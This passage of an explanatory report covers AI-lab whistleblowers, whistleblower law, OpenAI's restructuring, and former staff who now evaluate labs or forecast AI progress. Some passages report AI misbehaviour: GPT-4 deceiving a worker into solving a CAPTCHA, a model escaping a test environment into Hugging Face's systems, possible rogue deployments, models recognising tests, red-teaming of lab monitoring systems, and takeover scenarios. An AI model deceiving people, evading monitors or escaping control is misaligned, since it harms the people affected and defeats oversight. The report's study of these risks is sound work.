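2. They should give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
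3. They should let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely given up its ban on criticism twelve days earlier, but the wording about equity went further than the company's promise not to cancel shares. A private company can also punish a critic by excluding her when it lets people sell their shares.

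The fourth request was the hardest for a company to accept, because it left an employee to judge whether the other channels had failed. She might be wrong, and the documents she published might help a rival or a hacker. The signatories tried to address this by agreeing that people should first use a proper anonymous process once one existed. This gave companies that disliked the fourth request a good reason to adopt the second, which called for such a process.

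Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone looking for dramatic revelations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times interview was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but days later it told the Times that Bing had tried out an early version in India before a joint safety board had reviewed it. This was strong corroboration because Microsoft was speaking against its own interests. The incident was small, but it showed that Kokotajlo's second-hand information could be accurate and that a company's first denial could be wrong.

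The letter made few other accusations because its signatories were asking for permission to make them. It was therefore a good argument for changing the rules but poor evidence of how dangerous any lab was.

### A complaint and a hearing

OpenAI whistleblowers also went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Haugen had, to complain about the company's contracts. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 to the commission's chairman on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff seek its permission before talking to regulators and give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports that they asked the SEC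 to investigate the old agreements and review OpenAI's efforts to fix them.

OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports. The complaint's effect on Congress is easier to trace than its effect on the SEC, which usually keeps its investigations confidential. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned against gagging clauses for years, got a copy and wrote to Altman, citing the complaint, "Right to Warn" and press reports that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o (Grassley, 2024). He asked for the revised contracts and a record of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and nine months later he introduced a bill.

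In September 2024 a Senate subcommittee heard from several former insiders. One of them, William Saunders, had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years there, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. Saunders (2024) told the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that there were long periods when hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that the Superalignment researchers had been figuring things out as they went, and that many had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

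The security claim was the most useful thing Saunders told the senators, because he had seen the gaps himself and OpenAI's records could have confirmed or refuted it. But he brought no documents, and no American regulator had a duty to check. His forecast that AGI might arrive in as little as three years rested more on judgement than on inside knowledge, though it seems less extravagant now than it did then.

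Saunders asked for independent testing before and after release, a clear government contact for worried employees and legal protection for those who used it. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, testified at the same hearing, as did Helen Toner, who had voted as an OpenAI board member to dismiss Altman. Saunders acknowledged that the witnesses had different worries about AI but thought they could agree on remedies. The dispute between people worried about present harms and people worried about losing control of AI mattered less for the question of whether employees could safely talk to senators.

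### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. They do little for a researcher who thinks her employer is about to do something legal but catastrophic. Three newer measures are meant to fill part of this gap.

| | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | California's SB 53 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed; still in a Senate committee in mid-2026 | In force since January 2026 | Reporting channel open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since August 2026 |
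| Who is covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a work connection to the company, including contractors and shareholders |
| What they may report | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the act, or a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the EU's AI Act |
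| Former staff | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |

Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill would protect reports to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a supervisor with power to act. A company could not use a secrecy agreement to prevent these reports. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

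Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but list several weaknesses. An employee might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a lab could point to almost any half-hearted measure and claim that the employee had no protection. The bill also leaves out researchers at independent organisations who test a lab's models, and its remedies do not mention equity, which OpenAI had threatened to take away.

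California's law sets a higher bar for warnings about danger. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. She can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell her what they are doing about her report.

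The European channel is an encrypted website run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It accepts anonymous reports. European law protects former employees much as it protects current ones, and it can also protect someone who tells the public, for instance if officials have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But a researcher in San Francisco who loses her job would probably find it hard to enforce European employment protections against a Californian employer.

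Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which the differences would matter. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Existing federal law might not have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government, because she would have been reporting a danger rather than a crime. The proposed act probably would protect her, but SB 53 might not unless she could reasonably expect harm on the scale it requires.

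None of the American measures would have helped Kokotajlo much in May 2024. He wanted to say publicly that the race to build AGI was reckless, and neither the bill nor SB 53 protects newspaper interviews. They suit people who have a specific fact to report to an official, which is also the strongest kind of evidence a former employee can offer. Former employees who want to make general criticisms still depend mostly on companies leaving non-disparagement clauses out of their contracts.

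Proving retaliation is difficult too. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned product and raised concerns about children. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denied the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a law can't change that, but the federal bill would ease her burden of proof, since she would have to show only that her warning contributed to the dismissal.

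In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, offered an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions, but it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That might put parts of SB 53 in doubt.

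### The fight over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary, controlled by the charity's board, to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the charity would own shares but which it would no longer control. Several groups tried to stop the change, and former employees joined them in two ways.

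Elon Musk, an early donor who had left the board in 2018, was already suing OpenAI. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the case went on, but Fortune (2025) reports that she offered an early trial. On 11 April twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Hilton and Rosie Campbell, asked her to accept a brief supporting Musk's argument that OpenAI was betraying its mission. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an accompanying declaration by Todor Markov, who called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about the exit agreements. Markov had concluded that OpenAI used its charter, which promises to put humanity's interests first, as a smoke screen to attract idealistic recruits.

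Markov's incentives were mixed. He told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. But he had joined Anthropic, which would gain from OpenAI's difficulties. His accusation about Altman's honesty was partly an inference from the signed documents, which anyone could read, and partly a judgement about a man he plainly disliked.

The judge refused the former employees' brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. They mainly had knowledge of the facts to offer, but courts normally take facts from witnesses whom the other side can question.

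On 23 April a different group wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could stop the restructuring. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counts more than 30 signatories, including nine former employees. Hinton, Mitchell and Russell also signed. The signatories asked the officials to halt the plan, demand more information and keep the charity in control. OpenAI's spokesperson said that some of "these former employees" now worked at Anthropic. None of the former employees who signed the letter worked there, though Markov, who had signed only the court brief, did.

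### Who changed OpenAI's plan?

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead on 28 October. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general also obtained a promise that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions. The foundation has a safety committee that can stop the release of a model.

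The attorneys general deserve most of the credit, because OpenAI needed their consent and was short of time. Goldman notes that it had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment round, so a long delay alone would have been expensive. Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing the plan since 2024. She and her Californian counterpart probably did not need a letter in late April to recognize that control of the charity mattered.

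Musk's lawsuit added a risk that a court would later undo the deal. In February 2025 he had led a $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to undervalue them. But he ran a rival AI company, so officials had good reason to keep their distance. A coalition of Californian charities, foundations and labour groups, which had no competing AI business, pressed the state's attorney general mainly to ensure that the charity got a fair price.

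The former employees concentrated on whether the charity would keep control of the company. They could explain why a charity with billions of dollars but no power over the company might fail in its purpose, and they could testify that OpenAI had used its unusual structure to recruit them. This probably strengthened the attorneys general's position and made a purely financial settlement harder to defend. But the attorneys general already had the power to act, and the same outcome seems quite likely without the former employees' support. The former employees also did not get everything they wanted. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation's independence depends heavily on whether these directors will sometimes overrule decisions they made for the company.

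Musk's case reached trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and this time Campbell testified as a witness. Piedmont Exedra reports that she described OpenAI turning from research towards products, and told the jury she had left after it broke up her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. Under cross-examination, she agreed that developing commercial AI products took a lot of computing power but said that OpenAI did not necessarily need it to achieve its mission. Natasha McCauley, who left the board in 2023, said in recorded testimony that she and other directors had doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them.

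On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury therefore never decided whether any of this was a breach of trust. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the charity. According to Fortune (2026), Musk said he would appeal, but the judge told his lawyer that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot" because so much evidence supported the jury's finding.

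The trial put former insiders' accounts on the public record, under oath and open to challenge, which the rejected brief could not have done. It also associated those accounts with a plaintiff whom OpenAI's lawyer accused of trying to sabotage a competitor. The restrictions that now apply to OpenAI came from the attorneys general in 2025, and the verdict left them in place.

### Did the critics all leave?

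By August 2024 Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was losing its critics, much as the Nigerian railways had in Hirschman's account. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his estimate that of about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI, only about 16 remained. Those who had left included Leike, Sutskever, Markov and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Kokotajlo said they had not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

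Losing 14 of 30 people in about eight months is a large loss, since only four would have left in that time if annual turnover were a fifth. But Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so he relied partly on what friends told him, and the total depends on whom he counted as a safety researcher. He also conceded that he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Schulman, for example, said he was going to Anthropic to concentrate on safety research and denied that OpenAI had failed to support it. Several of those who left, including Schulman and Leike, took their expertise to a competitor.

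OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. It did not address Kokotajlo's numbers. Kokotajlo also described a chilling effect on people who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over that research. He and Saunders had just written to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that OpenAI's objections to the bill did not seem to be in good faith. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

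Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of the people who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI had also set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. A count of resignations doesn't include these changes. It also doesn't include safety researchers who keep their jobs but lose the team that let them speak as a group, as can happen when a company disbands a team. OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its adviser Miles Brundage left.

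OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to help keep the company to its purpose. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given its six or seven members other jobs. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

By that summer Achiam had left as well. The Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* lists him with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the company's only dedicated ethicist. OpenAI did not replace Bakalar. A spokesperson said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams worked on it. Bakalar had also argued at a conference that no AI developer should rely on one person as its moral centre. But sharing responsibility across teams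 works only if someone on each team has the time and authority to object, and OpenAI offered no evidence that this was the case.

Three senior exits in a few weeks are weak evidence about the hundreds of more junior staff, and Bakalar gave no reason for hers. OpenAI had also grown a great deal since 2024, so it could have had more safety researchers than before even if they were a smaller share of its staff. After Leike left, four people who still worked at OpenAI signed "Right to Warn" anonymously, so some critics had certainly stayed. OpenAI still had people whose objections could hold up a product in September 2026, when it shelved a new model that had fallen short in alignment tests.

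## Former lab staff who built evaluators and forecasting groups

Several people who left OpenAI kept influencing the AI debate after their inside knowledge had gone out of date. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes started a group that labs later allowed to test their models. Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote forecasts that relied mostly on public data, so readers could judge the arguments without having to trust the writers' inside knowledge. This work has outlasted most resignation statements, but the people who produced it disagree sharply about what governments should do.

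### From OpenAI to METR

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He left in early 2021 without a public quarrel and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, started the center's evaluation project in 2022.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the project early access to their models. In its best-known test, Barnes's team checked whether GPT-4 could gather money and copy itself to new computers without help. It couldn't, but it told a worker on an odd-job website that it had poor eyesight and persuaded them to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The team could not train the model further or test the final version, so a determined user might have got the model to do more.

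The project separated from Christiano's centre in late 2023 and took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to METR. Its founders had not attacked OpenAI when they left, which probably helped persuade labs to let them back in. Not attacking OpenAI also gave critics a reason to doubt METR's independence later.

### What labs let evaluators see

At first, labs mostly let outsiders test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates. But METR had little time to test them, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

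Outside testers would miss some dangers even if they had unlimited time with a finished model. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside a company long before its release. The paper gives the example of the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems, a problem that arose much earlier in development than outside testers usually looked.

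Labs gradually shared more information with METR. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared a full draft of an Anthropic risk report with the public version and judged that the cuts were justified on balance. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information for a joint study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without the company's control, but could not make them hard to shut down.

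METR also tried to break the systems that labs use to watch their own AI agents. One of its employees spent three weeks on this at Anthropic. Another did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses, which the companies could then fix.

### Who controls what gets published

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators would be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over publication, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One proposal under discussion was to have lab employees observe the evaluators as they worked.

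Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

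| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, to answer four agreed questions |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for sensitive information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
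| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
| What evaluators can say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI set narrower limits on scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the first assessments will focus on models during training and internal use. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and can choose what to look for. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to outside oversight.

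NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

He also quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it makes the evaluators less useful to a worried employee, since her word alone isn't enough for them to publish a warning.

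### Is METR independent enough?

METR soon used its access to check one of Anthropic's public claims. Anthropic had told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this claim less confidently in the private version. METR calculated from that version's figures that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

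A former employee could hardly have made this correction, because she would not have seen the latest figures. But readers have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is sensible if speed is the danger, but it makes the most important evidence the hardest to publish. Like Pugwash, METR gave up some openness to reach people who could act.

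Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that these ties have not stopped it from speaking out. But Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a more serious problem, because METR might soften a harsh finding to keep its access and nobody outside would know.

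Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the examiners governments place in large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming, objected that bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, while evaluators can only investigate and report. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting, also reports her view that evaluators a company chooses and can ignore look much like an internal compliance department.

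Evaluators' funding can also cast doubt on their independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better. METR is better placed because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even a fully independent evaluator could not simply certify a lab as safe, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control. Researchers need to see the evidence to improve the methods. METR's access has strengthened outside oversight, but it still depends on the companies' permission. A law that guaranteed access and let regulators see the unredacted reports would do more to fix this than a contract with better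 terms.

### Miles Brundage and auditing

Miles Brundage had argued for outside audits of AI companies since at least 2020, while working at OpenAI. He was its senior adviser on AGI readiness when he left in October 2024. In his farewell essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI.

His main complaint was about publishing. So many people at OpenAI now reviewed what its researchers wrote that he found it hard to publish on subjects he considered important. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's rules, which made the complaint more believable. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. OpenAI offered him funding and early access to models for his next project, but he hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence.

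In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute with $7.5 million. It develops standards for auditors but does not audit labs, so it can criticise a company without risking its access. A paper he wrote with many colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors run short tests and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could detect deliberate deception well enough for rival countries to rely on the result in a treaty. METR and Apollo are still far from the highest level because the companies decide what evidence the public can see.

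### The "AI 2027" scenario

Kokotajlo, who had risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, started the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 he and four co-authors, including Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

"AI 2027" began with a measurement METR had published a few weeks earlier. METR timed how long skilled people took to complete software tasks, then found the length of task that each AI model could succeed at half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024. "AI 2027" extended the trend to predict when AI would match the best programmers at an AI company. It then estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from there to superintelligence, and shortened that time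 because AI would be doing more and more of the research. It also drew on war games and comments from around a hundred people.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent around the end of the year. China steals a model from OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, which has to decide whether to slow down after finding signs that its best system is working against it. In one ending, the company races on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and keeps control of its AI, though a small group gains enormous power. AI 2027 presented its timeline as plausible, not certain. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028, and some of his co-authors expected later dates.

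Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027". Few former lab employees get a warning that high in government. Vance seemed to take the danger seriously, but he didn't support a pause when the interviewer asked about one, because he worried that China would carry on while America stopped.

The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling of task length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, an infinite number of doublings takes

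4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, each doubling takes less time than the last, so AI would be able to do tasks of any length in under four years, almost regardless of what it can do today. Getting from 15-minute tasks to ones that take a working year needs 13 doublings, or about 34 months. Starting from tasks a thousand times shorter needs ten more doublings, but these add only about seven months, compared with 45 if the doubling time were constant. Titotal also showed that the curve fitted past data badly and was presented with little supporting evidence.

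Lifland conceded several mistakes in his reply but defended the idea of accelerating growth. He argued that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. This is plausible, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 10%, which the date depends on heavily.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier forecast. It also checked the 2025 predictions in its scenario, AI 2027, and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In 2026, as AI improved faster, the group moved its dates earlier. These frequent changes make the forecast a poor basis for planning around a particular year, but they also show that the group was willing to correct itself in public.

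By late 2026, the original AI 2027 scenario looked more accurate than it had a year earlier. It predicted that AI would double the speed of research at the fictional company OpenBrain by about the end of 2026, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic that autumn. The two measures are not identical, and a correct guess about 2026 doesn't guarantee that superintelligence will follow in 2027. But the scenario's central claim, that AI would soon greatly speed up AI research, no longer depends on extrapolating from past trends.

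### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until April 2024, when the company fired him for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company was actually angry about his memo warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied firing him over his security concerns.

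That June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms contributed another threefold. Together these make roughly a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He thought a similar gain had taken models from preschooler level in 2019 to clever high-schooler level in 2023, so another could plausibly produce AGI by 2027. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers might then fit a decade of progress into a year.

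Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo largely agreed up to this point, but Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China did. He expected the government to take over the effort by 2027 or 2028, move the work to secure sites and use its lead to make the technology safe. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Its proposal resembled his, though others in Washington already had similar ideas.

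They disagree mainly over how hard alignment is and whether rivals can reach an agreement they can verify. If a few months' lead is enough to make a superintelligent system safe, winning the race could be the least bad option. If it isn't, the winner also loses control, as in the darker ending of "AI 2027". Knowledge of OpenAI in 2024 could not settle either question, because nobody there had solved alignment or negotiated with the Chinese government.

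Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on his forecasts, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. This shows that he and his backers believed the forecasts. It also gives him a financial stake in the building boom he recommends, which is a reason to be more cautious about his policy advice than about his calculations.

### Christiano's return to OpenAI

Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026 as a director of its nonprofit foundation and a member of its safety committee. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. His appointment gave him a vote on a committee that can stop a model's release, a power METR lacks.

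He remained outspoken, opening the Hinton Lectures in November with a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field reports that he saw meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by a takeover he meant that AI systems would run the world and people who tried to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person facing the US military. A "high" risk need not be more likely than not. A week later he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

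Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, but his position makes the warning more credible, because the warning could hurt a company he helps to govern and he can see more of OpenAI's current work than he could have as an outsider. However, he mostly pointed to public evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems and METR's findings. METR grew out of his own organisation, so its support for his view isn't fully independent, but its findings came from Anthropic's data rather than from him.

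Christiano also shared Aschenbrenner's worry that labs could not protect their secrets. Aschenbrenner wanted to secure the labs so that America could stay ahead, but Christiano wanted them to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, which he thought would take months and perhaps a year. Otherwise a rival could steal the improvements and race ahead just when a lab slowed down for safety. He admitted that few people held this view. He thought such a pause would probably happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but he did not say whether any of his fellow directors supported it.

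## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's farewell to OpenAI in 2024. Coxon published no documents and accused no one of breaking a rule. His most important claim was about what people inside the labs believed, and some of them confirmed it within a day.

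### What Coxon said

Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

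Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. As paddo points out, Dario Amodei founded Anthropic on this argument, and Coxon gave it as his reason for leaving.

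Coxon also wrote that executives tried to sound sensible in the press but admitted their fear in private. He thought the last stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Forlini (2026) complained that he never told people what to do about this. That is a little unfair, since his sixth post suggested that the solution might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But only governments or the companies themselves could bring about a ban, and he didn't explain how they might agree on one.

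Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, but he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

The next day Coxon gave an interview to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors but worried that it would. He said that racing forces a company to take shortcuts, including in how carefully it oversees its models. He also thought that people at the labs were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI or China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

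This admission makes Coxon more believable, because someone who only wanted to damage Anthropic would hardly have volunteered it. It also greatly weakens his claim that "neither company is acting responsibly", at least as a statement about anything he had witnessed at Anthropic. He was calling it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, and people can agree or disagree with that without knowing anything about Anthropic's internal affairs.

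Coxon was not a whistleblower in the usual sense, although Axios' headline called him one. William Saunders told senators about gaps in OpenAI's security that the company's records could have confirmed or refuted, whereas Coxon made no such claim for a regulator to check. The most concrete thing he told Axios was that models now recognise when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The labs had already published evidence of this, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

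Some public evidence supported Coxon's claim about the race. Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Training began on 28 August, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still dealing with incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Four months or six weeks?

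Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months, which would mean he started in early May. But according to paddo, the Daily Caller reported that he joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeats a report that he was there for about six weeks but says it may have been a few months.

Coxon's own figure for how long he worked at Anthropic is probably the best. He gave it in an on-the-record interview, where he also said that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests and that he had left two months short of that. Anthropic could easily have contradicted that detail. The shorter figures came from critics outside the company.

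Whether he spent six weeks or four months at Anthropic matters less than it seems. Six weeks is enough to learn what colleagues say in casual conversation, but even four months is too short to watch a company make many hard decisions. Either way, he had spent more than two and a half years at OpenAI, so his opinion of OpenAI deserves more weight than his opinion of Anthropic. Most coverage emphasized Anthropic instead because that was the company he had left. Fortune even wrote in its headline for the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that he had spent three years "at the lab".

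People who work on pretraining, as Coxon did, can see how quickly models are improving and how much computing power the company is adding. They have much less contact with the people who test whether a finished model is safe, or with the managers who decide whether to release it. Coxon was therefore well placed to say that progress "is not slowing", but he knew about the state of alignment research mostly from other people.

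### The equity he lost and the equity he kept

"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public in June, and Nolan reports that its valuation was expected to approach $2 trillion. Coxon must have known that even the first instalment of his shares might be worth a lot of money, and he could have kept it and posted the same words if he had waited until November.

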